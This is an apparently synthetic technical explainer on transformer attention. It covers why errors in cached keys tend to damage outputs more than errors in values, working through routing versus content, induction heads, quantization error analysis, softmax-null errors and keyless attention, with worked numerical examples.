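# Keys and values in transformer attention: routing, content and why keys are more easily damaged

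## How an attention head decides where to read and what to read

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses attention to move information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, and most large language models still follow it. Many attention heads run in parallel, and each computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head matches one token's query against other tokens' keys to determine which tokens to read from, and those tokens' values hold the information it reads.

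While a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. Engineers compress these keys and values to save space, and researchers add noise to them to learn how the model works. Both groups have often found that a model tolerates errors in its values better than errors in its keys. The arithmetic inside a single head determines whether this difference comes from the way attention works or from something incidental about the errors.

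### Scores, weights and output

A transformer maintains one running vector per token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or word piece, and every layer adds its own output to it. At any depth, then, the stream equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have written. A head reads a token's stream vector x through three learned matrices:

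q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

Suppose the head is at work on the current token, with query q, and can read n tokens with keys k_1 to k_n and values v_1 to v_n. It first gives each of them an attention score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in a key:

s_j = q·k_j / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

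p_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

o = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_n v_n

The head's output is o = Σ p_j v_j, where p = softmax(q·k_j/√d). A fourth learned matrix, W_O, maps o back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. A model that generates text from left to right also needs a mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity and so its weight to zero.

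Dividing the scores by √d controls how sharp the weights are. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the coordinates of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more dimensions tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. They suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which hampers training.

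Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, because the ratio of two weights is p_i/p_j = exp(s_i − s_j). A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and a token that scores five points higher gets about 148 times.

A small example shows all the steps. Let d = 4 and q = (4, 0, 0, 0), and let the head read three tokens. The values have only two coordinates, which the formula allows.

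| Token | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.721 | (1, 0) | (0.721, 0) |
| 2 | (1.5, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.265 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.265) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.013 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

For the first token the dot product is 4 × 2 = 8, and dividing by √4 = 2 gives a score of 4. The exponentials of the three scores are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to 75.7, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The output is about (0.721, 0.265). The head reads mostly from the first token, less from the second, and hardly at all from the third. Its margin, the gap in score between the leading token and the nearest competitor, is 1. Only the first coordinate of each key matters for this query, since q is zero everywhere else, but the other coordinates could matter for another query.

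### Many heads, one cache

One head produces one set of weights per token, and so one blend of values. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices and 64-coordinate vectors, in a model whose residual stream had 512 coordinates. The heads do not interact within a layer. In the usual description, the model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as each head adding its own contribution to the stream.

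A transformer generates text one token at a time. Under the mask, a new token cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model can store them in a KV cache and reuse them. At each step, the model computes one new query, key and value per head, appends the key and value to the cache, and reads the cache to compute the scores and the weighted sum. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) identified this repeated reading from memory as the main reason generation is slow on modern hardware. The model discards each query after one use, but an error in a stored key or value recurs at every later step that reads that token.

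*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a cache of 768 KiB per token for Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its 24 layers four times per token and stores separate keys and values for each pass. Once the cache holds more than about 12,800 tokens, it accounts for more memory traffic than the model's parameters. An ordinary model of that size has a smaller cache because it stores only one pass, but its cache also grows with the length of the text.

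Shazeer proposed shrinking the cache by having all heads in a layer share a single key and a single value per token, while each head kept its own query. This saves the most memory but lowers quality somewhat. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which the query heads are split into groups and each group shares one key head and one value head. On a large T5 model (a text-to-text transformer from Google), the average score over seven datasets was 47.2 with separate keys and values, 47.1 with eight groups and 46.6 with a single shared pair. The time per sample was 1.51, 0.28 and 0.24 seconds, respectively. According to *HydraHead* (2026), modern large language models mostly use the grouped form. Sharing also spreads damage, because an error in one stored key disturbs the scores of every query head in its group, and an error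 in one stored value affects the outputs of those same heads.

The attention formula doesn't depend on word order, so the model needs another source of position information. Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*, adds this information to the queries and keys. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers. RoPE groups the coordinates of each vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly, down to roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and the dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their angles, so position affects the score only through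 how far apart the tokens are. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so only the key carries a rotation that encodes position alongside its description of the token.

### Routing and content

Keys and values enter the formula at different places, and Elhage and colleagues made that separation precise by eliminating both from the notation. Write x_i for the stream vector of the current token and x_j for that of a token it may read. Leaving RoPE aside, substituting the definitions of q and k into the score gives

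s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d

W_Q and W_K occur here only as the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The same substitution for the vector that the head adds to the stream gives

h_i = Σ_j p_ij W_O W_V x_j

where W_V and W_O occur only as the product W_OV = W_O W_V. The first product is the QK circuit, which sets where the head reads. The second is the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it reads a given token. (Elhage and colleagues also trace both circuits outward to the vocabulary, so that in a one-layer model each becomes a table of token pairs.)

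Queries and keys determine routing, which is the choice of which tokens a head reads and with what weights. Values carry the content, which is the information the head moves once those weights are set. *Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on a method for compressing the key-value cache, applies the same distinction to errors: a distorted key can send attention to the wrong position, while a distorted value changes what the head reads after routing.

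The split is exact in the sense that, when the weights p_j are held constant, the output is a linear function of the values. Doubling every value in the example doubles the output, to about (1.443, 0.531), and an error added to one value changes the output by that error times the token's weight, whatever the other values are. The output is not linear in the keys. Doubling every key in the example raises the scores to 8, 6 and 0 and changes the weights to about 0.881, 0.119 and 0.0003, so the output moves to about (0.881, 0.119), and its second coordinate falls by more than half.

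Elhage and colleagues extend this to a whole model. They imagine running the model once, recording every head's attention weights, and then running it again with those weights instead of computing new ones. In a transformer with only attention layers, and with the normalization steps set aside, the final scores for the next token in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Full language models also have non-linear layers between the attention layers, so in them the linearity holds only within each head.

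Experimenters can use the same separation without freezing anything. *RippleKV* (2026) measures each layer's sensitivity by adding noise to its cached values but not its cached keys, which leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. The weights in later layers may change, because those layers compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that the noise has already altered, and heads in different layers do build on each other's output.

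The model computes a token's key and value from the same stream vector x_j, so anything that changes x_j changes both. Someone can damage one and spare the other only after the model has computed and stored them, which is why so much of the evidence on fragility comes from the KV cache. RoPE complicates the QK side by inserting a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The head therefore has, in effect, a different QK matrix for each distance but a single OV matrix for all distances.

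Freezing the weights also hides how a head arrives at them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentioned an Aunt Sally and ended at a later "Aunt". An earlier analysis with frozen attention had correctly traced the model's answer, "Sally", to the first "Sally" in the prompt, but it did not explain why the heads read that token rather than another. The scores are easy to decompose because each is linear in the query-side stream and in the key-side stream separately, but the weights are harder because each token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens the head could read.

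### Three ways to count an error

Keys are more fragile than values if the same amount of error damages the output more when it is in the keys. The literature measures that amount in at least three ways. Absolute error is the length of the difference between the damaged vector and the original. Relative error is that length divided by the length of the original vector. The third measure is the number of bits of storage removed from each number, regardless of the resulting error.

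These measures give different results even in the worked example. The first key has length √5, about 2.24, and the first value has length 1. An absolute error of 0.1 is therefore 4.5 percent of the key but 10 percent of the value, while a relative error of 10 percent is 0.22 on the key and 0.1 on the value. Key coordinates in the example run from 0 to 2 and value coordinates from 0 to 1, so if two bits per number allow four evenly spaced levels, the levels are 0.67 apart for keys and 0.33 apart for values. With the same number of bits, rounding errors can therefore be twice as large in the keys.

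Published comparisons of keys and values use different measures of error. *RippleKV* uses a relative measure, scaling its noise to the length of each value vector. *D-Quant* (2026) compares them by storage. It reports that keys are more sensitive to quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) and gives them a larger share of the storage. It attributes this sensitivity to key errors entering before the softmax, whose exponential can amplify them, while value errors enter afterwards and are only averaged by the head. Other reports don't fit neatly under any of the three measures. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) tried to steer a model by arithmetic on its cached keys and values. Editing keys cut coherence to 27 percent at a steering strength of 1.0, after which it edited only values. The drop is large, but the same steering strength can produce errors of quite different lengths in keys and in values.

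Storing keys in fewer bits can do more damage than doing the same to values, even when the model is more sensitive to equal-sized errors in values. Lu and colleagues compared the two in Ouro-1.4B on 64 worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. They first estimated how strongly the model's next-token probabilities react to a small error of fixed size in each stored number, and values accounted for 94 percent of that sensitivity. They then simulated 4-bit storage of keys alone and of values alone and measured how far the probabilities moved, and keys accounted for 89 percent of the damage. The results differ because rounding caused much larger errors in the keys. When they multiplied each number's sensitivity by the square of its actual rounding error, the estimate also assigned about 89 percent to keys. Ouro is unusual in running its layers repeatedly, and values from the last pass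 alone held 64 percent of the sensitivity, so the proportions may well differ in ordinary transformers.

*HeadQ* (2026) argues that no measure of raw storage error can rank damage correctly in all cases, since a large key error may leave every attention weight unchanged while a smaller one shifts them. It proposes measuring key errors by how they change the attention scores, and value errors by their size after attention weighting.

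Keys can thus appear more fragile than values because of attention itself, the size of the errors they happen to receive, or the way damage is measured. If the softmax is responsible, keys should do worse even when keys and values receive errors of equal size. If the size of the errors is responsible, equalizing them should shrink or reverse the gap, as it did in Ouro.

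## Evidence that keys route and values carry content, and where the division fails

The division between keys and values within a single head follows from the algebra, but that doesn't establish that trained models use keys to find tokens and values to carry information from them, or that the division holds when one layer's output feeds the next. Researchers have investigated this by changing the contents of a head's keys while leaving its values alone, and by tracking how attention weights and values develop during training.

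### The induction head

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a story and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this. The earlier head, working at "Dursley", reads the previous token and writes the identity of "Mrs" into the residual stream there. The later head, which is the induction head, computes the key for "Dursley" from that stream, so the key records that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, its query matches this key and "Dursley" receives most of the weight. The value for "Dursley" carries that token's identity, which the head copies into the current token's stream, making "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

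B's key therefore encodes what preceded B, and its value encodes what B is.

A model with one layer cannot form this circuit. Each score in its heads depends on just two tokens, the one that reads and the one it may read, and at that depth B's stream holds nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues removed the obstacle by changing only the keys. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes a token's key with the key of the previous token:

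k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The model learns one number α per head, and the function σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula for the values does not change.

The test was in-context learning, a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss (the penalty for poor predictions) between the 50th and the 500th token. Ordinary models with two or more layers acquire most of this ability early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when the difference grows from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats while induction heads form. Ordinary one-layer models never acquire much of it, but one-layer models with smeared keys did, and deeper models with smeared keys acquired it sooner. These models trained from scratch, so their values could also adapt to the new keys, but ordinary one-layer models were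 limited by information missing from their keys.

Olsson and colleagues also deleted heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Deleting a head removes both its routing and its content, so this result shows that the heads matter but not how keys and values divide those roles.

Olsson and colleagues gave attention heads in a 13-billion-parameter model two scores that help separate routing from content. The prefix-matching score measures whether a head reads the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and the copying score measures whether the head makes the token it reads more likely. A head that copies text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head that tracks translations between English, French and German scored 0.85 for prefix matching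 but only 0.20 for copying. The translation head reads from the right places but doesn't simply copy what is there, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

Other researchers have separated a head's inputs by patching, which means copying internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. A head computes its query, key and value with three different matrices, so an experimenter can patch the input to one matrix without changing the input to the other two. Kamath and colleagues credit patching experiments with identifying QK circuits for several tasks, including indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

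### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Patching shows that a head's keys matter for a task, but not which information in them produces the match. Kamath and colleagues addressed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method they call QK attribution. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a stream vector as a sum of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the stream, and researchers label it by the kind of text that activates it. Write the current token's stream as x_i = Σ_a α_a f_a + r_i and the other token's as x_j = Σ_b β_b f_b + r_j, where α and β are the strengths of the features and r collects a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. The score then becomes

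s_ij = (1/√d) Σ_a Σ_b α_a β_b f_aᵀ W_QK f_b + terms containing r_i or r_j

Each term in the double sum pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, and raises the score if positive or lowers it if negative. A researcher can therefore sort the terms by size to see which pairs made the head attend to a token.

In the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" favoured both name tokens in general and tokens with a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. Kamath and colleagues scaled that feature down at the "Sally" token, but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The heads' values still contained the name, but the heads no longer moved it to the second "Aunt". Few published interventions isolate the key side this cleanly, but this one covers a single prompt and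 required changes in about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads.

In a longer prompt, where the model must complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one attention score combined several independent matches. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and aunt-name features in the query matched those in the key, while the cross-pairings contributed little. A key can thus hold several descriptions of its token, and different parts of the query match different descriptions.

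The method explains attention scores but not attention weights, and finding out which competing tokens received less attention, and why, still takes manual inspection. It also misses position information that RoPE adds after the head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream.

### Which settles first in training

If routing and content are separate jobs, a model might learn one before the other. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, report this pattern in small transformers trained on puzzles with known correct probabilities. In one puzzle, each sequence follows a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some of the pairs and then a new input, whose output it can only narrow down by ruling out those already used. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, each with a correct probability of one quarter.

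No model can beat guessing among the remaining outputs, so Agarwal and colleagues measured calibration instead of accuracy. They compared the uncertainty of the model's prediction with the uncertainty the evidence justifies. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters came within 0.003 bits of the justified uncertainty on average over 2,000 new mappings.

The keys in the model's first layer pointed in nearly perpendicular directions for different input tokens, which makes it easier for a query to match one token without matching others. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. Agarwal and colleagues describe the attention maps as nearly unchanged between training steps 100,000 and 150,000. Over the same period, calibration improved, mostly late in the sequences, where few possible outputs remain. The attention outputs for low-uncertainty cases,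 which had been tightly clustered, spread out along a smooth curve ordered by uncertainty.

They take this to mean that routing settles first and that values continue to refine what the heads deliver. However, the plots show attention outputs, which combine attention weights and values. The conclusion therefore depends on the weights having stayed nearly constant, and an attention map can look unchanged even when small weights shift.

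The gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust each number, give a reason to expect the pattern. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive them for a single head. Let L be the loss, let u_i be the gradient of L with respect to the head's output at token i, and let b_ij = u_i·v_j, which measures how far reading more of token j would raise the loss. Then

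∂L/∂s_ij = p_ij (b_ij − Σ_k p_ik b_ik)
∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i p_ij u_i

Training lowers a token's score if its value is more harmful than the weighted average and raises it if the value is less harmful. Once all the tokens a head reads are equally useful, the bracket is zero and the scores stop changing. They also nearly stop once one token holds almost all the weight, because that token's b_ij is then nearly the average and every other token's p_ij is close to zero. The value gradient has no such bracket, so it can stay large as long as the output contains errors, and values can keep changing after the weights have settled.

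The derivation covers one head in one layer, without the residual connection or normalization of a real transformer. A toy experiment with this set-up trained a head to predict symbols from a random chain. When the learning rate for values was ten times that for the other parameters, the head took about 430 steps to reach the loss it reached in 1,000 steps with a uniform rate. The experiment did not test the higher rate on all parameters, so the speed-up may simply come from larger updates.

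The first equation also contains v_j, and the score gradient passes on to the keys, so a head learns which positions to attend to based on how useful their values are. Although keys and values do different jobs in a trained head, those jobs develop together during training.

### How a value error becomes a routing error

The division is weakest between layers, because later heads compute their keys from a residual stream that already contains what earlier heads wrote through their values. The induction circuit depends on this because the earlier head's value output becomes part of B's key. Kamath and colleagues found the same mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the first "Sally", one group of heads read "Aunt" and wrote a feature meaning "the last token was Aunt". These heads also used content to locate the title, matching "first name" features in the query with "title preceding a name" features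 in the key.

Suppose then that an error e damages the value of token m in an earlier layer. A head at token i that gives token m the weight p_im adds p_im W_O e to token i's stream. Leaving aside normalization and the non-linear layers, a later head with key matrix W_K′ computes a key for token i that is off by

Δk_i = p_im W_K′ W_O e

and the score for any later query q shifts by q·Δk_i/√d. The shift is zero if the later head's key matrix ignores the directions in which the earlier head writes. It can be large where the two heads work as a pair.

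Suppose an induction head gives B a score of 5 when B's key holds the full record of A, and gives 19 other tokens a score of 0. B's weight is then about 0.89. If an error in the earlier value removes two-fifths of that record, B's score drops to 3 and its weight to about 0.51. B's own value is intact, but the head now outputs only about half of it, and the rest of the output comes from tokens the head should have ignored.

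An error in the values affects different vectors depending on when it occurs. If the values are damaged while the model processes a prompt, the damage enters the prompt tokens' streams and therefore their keys in later layers. If an engineer rounds the cached values only after the model has processed the prompt, the prompt's stored keys stay correct, but the error enters the stream of each newly generated token. There it changes the token's queries in later layers, along with the keys and values that the model caches for it. So even when an experiment damages only values, part of the harm it measures may come from misrouting in later layers.

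Damage to one head's routing can harm the model less than the arithmetic for that head suggests, because other heads can offset some of it. When Kamath and colleagues stopped one group of heads from reading "Sally", they suspected that heads in later layers began to read it instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads.

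### When the match itself is the information

Keys can hold far more than a token's identity or position. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that carried "B" to the answer matched on a "correct answer" feature in the keys at the second option. The model had done most of the work of answering before these heads computed their scores, and the keys held the result. The researchers tested this account by suppressing the feature at option B and adding it at A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

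With a yes-or-no question, the answer itself arises in the comparison between query and key. When the prompt asks whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model outputs "yes", and if "red" replaces "yellow", it outputs "no". Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that attend from the color word to the "banana" token. In "concordance" heads, yellow in the query and banana in the key raised the attention score, while red and banana lowered it. In "discordance" heads the signs were reversed. When they read "banana", concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads write one for discordant statements. The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out the color of a banana and compares it with the color in the prompt.

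Differences in which heads read the "banana" token explained the model's different answers to the two prompts. The features that the heads read there also differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the answers. Swapping a yellow feature for a red one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the model's answer from yes to no. The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

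The model would need two groups of heads because a single head cannot write "plausible" for yellow and "discordant" for red after reading the same value. A head's output from a token depends on that token's value and on W_O, and the query can change only the size of that output. A model can get around this by giving the two messages to different heads and using the attention scores to select between them. In such a circuit, keys still route and values still carry content within each head, but the information that separates yes from no comes from the routing. A key error could therefore reverse an answer even though every value is intact.

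### Attention without keys

Gao and Xu (2026), in *Keyless Attention*, tested whether a model needs keys at all. They removed the key matrix and compared queries directly with values, after passing each query through an extra learned matrix R:

s_ij = (R W_Q x_i)·v_j / √d

After training, R and W_Q merge into one matrix, so generation needs no extra step. The model stores only values, which halves the cache.

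For a single head as wide as the residual stream, using values in place of keys loses nothing in principle. If W_V has an inverse, replacing W_Qᵀ with W_Qᵀ W_K W_V⁻¹ on the query side reproduces all the original scores. Real heads are much narrower than the stream, and their values leave out most of what it contains. Gao and Xu prove that the equivalence still holds if the scores depend only on information that the values retain. A keyless head can match on a feature only if its values also carry that feature. A standard induction head can hold "preceded by A" in its keys and "is B" in its values, but a keyless one would need to hold both in the same value coordinates and use W_O to filter out "preceded by A".

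The results depended on the amount of training text. Gao and Xu trained five models, with and without keys, for several passes over about 30 million tokens. In four of the five, the keyless version had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error. For the design of Pythia 410M, a small open model, perplexity was 39.22 without keys and 40.99 with them. The exception was a 12-layer GPT-2, with 33.84 without keys and 33.71 with them. Most of these models began to overfit within a few passes, and the keyless versions overfitted more slowly, so removing keys may constrain a model in a way that helps when text is scarce.

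In a 3-billion-parameter model trained for a single pass through nearly a billion tokens, standard attention reached a lower perplexity than attention without keys, 24.83 against 25.80. Average accuracy on six tasks was almost equal, at 0.359 without keys and 0.355 with them, but several scores were near chance, including 0.240 and 0.230 on a task with four options. Gao and Xu attribute the perplexity gap to slower learning. The gap might still persist with longer training, since a billion tokens is far less than developers normally use for a model of this size.

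Gao and Xu also trained a 12-layer GPT-2 with identical keys and values and no R. It did worse than standard attention, while the version with R matched standard attention. They conclude that routing needs its own matrix. But the product of W_Q and R has the same shape as W_Q, so the version without R can represent exactly the same functions. R must have helped by changing how the model learned.

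Gao and Xu attribute the slower overfitting to the removal of keys, which ties routing and content together during training, whereas in standard attention the two gradients are "fully decoupled". Their claim about standard attention conflicts with the score gradient that Agarwal and colleagues derived, which contains the values. The value matrix is missing from Gao and Xu's formula for the key gradient only because it is part of another term, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. Standard attention therefore also couples routing and content, though it lets each matrix specialize.

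Routing can therefore work without a separate key space, though having one seems to help at larger scale. In a keyless model, the scores and softmax still determine where the head reads. An error e in one stored vector shifts a score by (R W_Q x_i)·e/√d and also enters the weighted sum directly, so the same error acts as both a key error and a value error.

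## How an error in a key changes the output

When only the keys of a head are wrong, the error reaches the output through the attention scores, then the weights, then the weighted sum of the values. Each step can shrink or enlarge the error, and some errors disappear before they reach the weights.

### From the key to the output

Let δk_j be the error in the key of token j. A score is linear in its key, so it changes by

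ε_j = q·δk_j / √d

Only the part of the error that lies along the query counts, and a longer query turns the same key error into a larger score error. The softmax then multiplies each weight by exp(ε_j) and rescales the weights to sum to one:

p̂_j = p_j exp(ε_j) / Σ_l p_l exp(ε_l)

For small errors, exp(ε) is about 1 + ε. Write ε̄ = Σ_l p_l ε_l for the average score error, weighted by attention. The denominator is then about 1 + ε̄, and each weight changes by

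p̂_j − p_j ≈ p_j (ε_j − ε̄)

Multiplying by the values and summing gives the change in the output. Since ε̄ o = Σ_j p_j ε_j o, the sum has two equivalent forms:

δo ≈ Σ_j p_j (ε_j − ε̄) v_j = Σ_j p_j ε_j (v_j − o)

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeCo-Attention*, derive the first form for video-generating transformers. The second form shows the contribution of a single damaged key:

p_j (q·δk_j / √d) (v_j − o)

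A key error therefore changes the output little if its token has little weight, if the error barely changes the score, or if the token's value v_j is close to the head's output o. The value is also close to the output when the token has nearly all the weight, because o is then almost equal to v_j. If p_j is the token's weight and r_j is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, v_j − o equals (1 − p_j)(v_j − r_j), so the weight enters the formula as p_j(1 − p_j). This product is largest, at one quarter, when the token has half the weight. An error in a value is multiplied by p_j alone.

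The worked example had a query of (4, 0, 0, 0) and three tokens with scores of 4, 3 and 0. The table shows the effect of adding errors of length 0.75 to its keys.

| Keys | Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4, 3, 0 | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | (0.721, 0.265) |
| Key 1 moved by −0.75 along q | 2.5, 3, 0 | 0.366, 0.604, 0.030 | (0.366, 0.604) |
| Key 1 moved by +0.75 along q | 5.5, 3, 0 | 0.921, 0.076, 0.004 | (0.921, 0.076) |
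| Key 1 moved by 0.75 at right angles to q | 4, 3, 0 | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | (0.721, 0.265) |
| All three keys moved by −0.75 along q | 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | (0.721, 0.265) |

In the second row, the first key changes from (2, 0, 1, 0) to (1.25, 0, 1, 0) and its score falls by 4 × 0.75 / 2 = 1.5. That is more than the margin of 1, so the second token replaces the first as the one that receives the most weight. This change is called a route flip.

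The first-order formula predicts an output of about (0.420, 0.553) for this row. The predicted change is in the right direction but only about 85 percent as large as the true change. The formula also predicts that the opposite error, in the third row, will move the output equally far in the opposite direction. The output actually moves only a little more than half as far, because a token that already has the most weight has little left to gain.

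### Errors that the softmax cancels

The errors in the last two rows of the table do not change the output. An error at right angles to the query has a dot product of zero with it, so the score stays the same. Adding the same vector μ to every key changes every score by q·μ/√d, which does not affect the softmax output. The errors in the last row have three times the total squared length of the error that caused the route flip.

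*HeadQ* proves that these two kinds of error, which it calls softmax-null, account for everything that a given query ignores. It splits each key error into an average shared by all the tokens, a part along the query and a remainder at right angles to it:

δk_j = δ̄ + a_j q/‖q‖ + ν_j,  with q·ν_j = 0

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the query. Attention depends only on the differences between the numbers a_j. If a head reads 1,000 tokens with 128-coordinate keys, an error in the cached keys consists of 128,000 numbers, but for a given query only 999 independent combinations of them affect the weights.

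Of the two kinds of null error, an error at right angles to one query is less reliable, because it will usually affect the next query. A shared shift is harmless to every query, but only if it is the same for all the keys the head reads, including the current token's own key, after RoPE has rotated them. A shift introduced before the rotation is no longer shared afterwards, because RoPE turns it by a different angle at each position.

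A component shared by all keys can also do harm indirectly when software rounds the keys. *HeadQ* tested this by removing the average key from the cache and then restoring it before quantization. Restoring it did not change exact attention. But with a quantizer that rounds blocks of numbers on a fixed grid, it greatly increased the score errors in Pythia-160M, moderately increased them in two Qwen models, and had little effect in TinyLlama and GPT-2. The component used up part of the quantizer's range even though attention cancels it, which left coarser steps for the differences between keys. Per-channel quantization, which fits a separate scale to each coordinate, was unaffected.

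### Measuring the damage to attention

The output error mixes the damage to the weights with the differences among the values. To measure the damage to the weights alone, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_j p_j log(p_j / p̂_j). It is zero when the damaged weights equal the original ones and grows when tokens that mattered lose attention. Putting in the formula for p̂_j gives an exact expression:

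KL = log Σ_j p_j exp(ε_j − ε̄)

Now expand the exponential to second order. The linear terms average to zero by the definition of ε̄, so the sum is about 1 + ½ Σ_j p_j (ε_j − ε̄)². The logarithm of a number slightly above 1 is about its excess over 1, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ_j p_j (ε_j − ε̄)² = ½ εᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) ε

The local damage to attention is thus half the variance of the score errors, with each token weighted by its attention. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of attention weights, is the softmax's Fisher information matrix. Its rows sum to zero, so an error shared by all the scores cancels. The matrix also gives the derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores, so it appears in the formula for the output change.

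For the route flip in the example, the approximation gives 0.226 and the exact KL divergence is 0.260.

The softmax at the end of a language model, which turns final scores into next-token probabilities, also ignores any offset added equally to every score. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports that in a Phi model, a change to the quantizer increased the total squared error of those scores but lowered the KL divergence, because the total included such an offset.

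### Score errors predict damage better than key errors

If this account is right, the variance of the score errors should predict damage to attention, and the raw size of the key error should predict it poorly. *HeadQ*, published by independent researcher Jorge Ruiz Williams in May 2026, tested this on six models. At single steps of text generation, it replaced the cached keys with versions from a range of quantizers, at the same layers, heads and positions each time. It then ranked the results by each of the two measures and compared both rankings with the ranking by actual KL divergence. The table gives the Spearman correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

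| Model | Weighted score-error variance | Mean squared key error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.995 | 0.329 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.696 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.993 | 0.354 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.991 | 0.343 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.996 | 0.302 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.997 | 0.376 |

The high correlations for score-error variance are partly expected, because it is derived as an approximation to the quantity it predicts. They show that the errors of real quantizers usually stay within the range where the approximation ranks them correctly, although some quantizers often caused route flips in Pythia-160M where attention was highly concentrated. The low correlations for raw key error are more informative, because engineers commonly design quantizers to minimize this error. *HeadQ* gives no confidence intervals, and its text samples were short.

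Choosing a quantizer by raw key error can also lead to the wrong choice. On Qwen2-0.5B, *HeadQ* compared two methods that both used an average of three bits per key coordinate. The method designed to reproduce the keys had a mean squared key error of 0.082, compared with 0.137 for the method designed to preserve scores. But the key-reproducing method had a KL divergence of 0.404, compared with 0.052 for the other, and its output error was nearly three times as large. GPT-2 showed the same reversal, but the difference in damage was smaller.

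These comparisons involve different quantizers, whose errors differ in many ways. *HeadQ* ran a stricter test that kept the size of the error constant and changed only its direction. It constructed three errors of equal mean square from a quantizer's rounding error: one that changed the scores, one that was softmax-null and one in random directions. It added each to the cached keys for a single generation step and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. On GPT-2, with three quantizers, the score-changing error moved the probabilities more than either of the others at all 48 sites. Its average KL divergence was 0.0028, 0.0012 and 0.0004 for the three quantizers, while no random error averaged more than 0.00004.

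Geometry roughly explains the size of that difference. GPT-2's keys have 64 coordinates, so on average one sixty-fourth of a random error's squared length lies along any given query. Damage that grows with the square of the score error should then be about 64 times smaller, or about 0.00004 instead of 0.0028.

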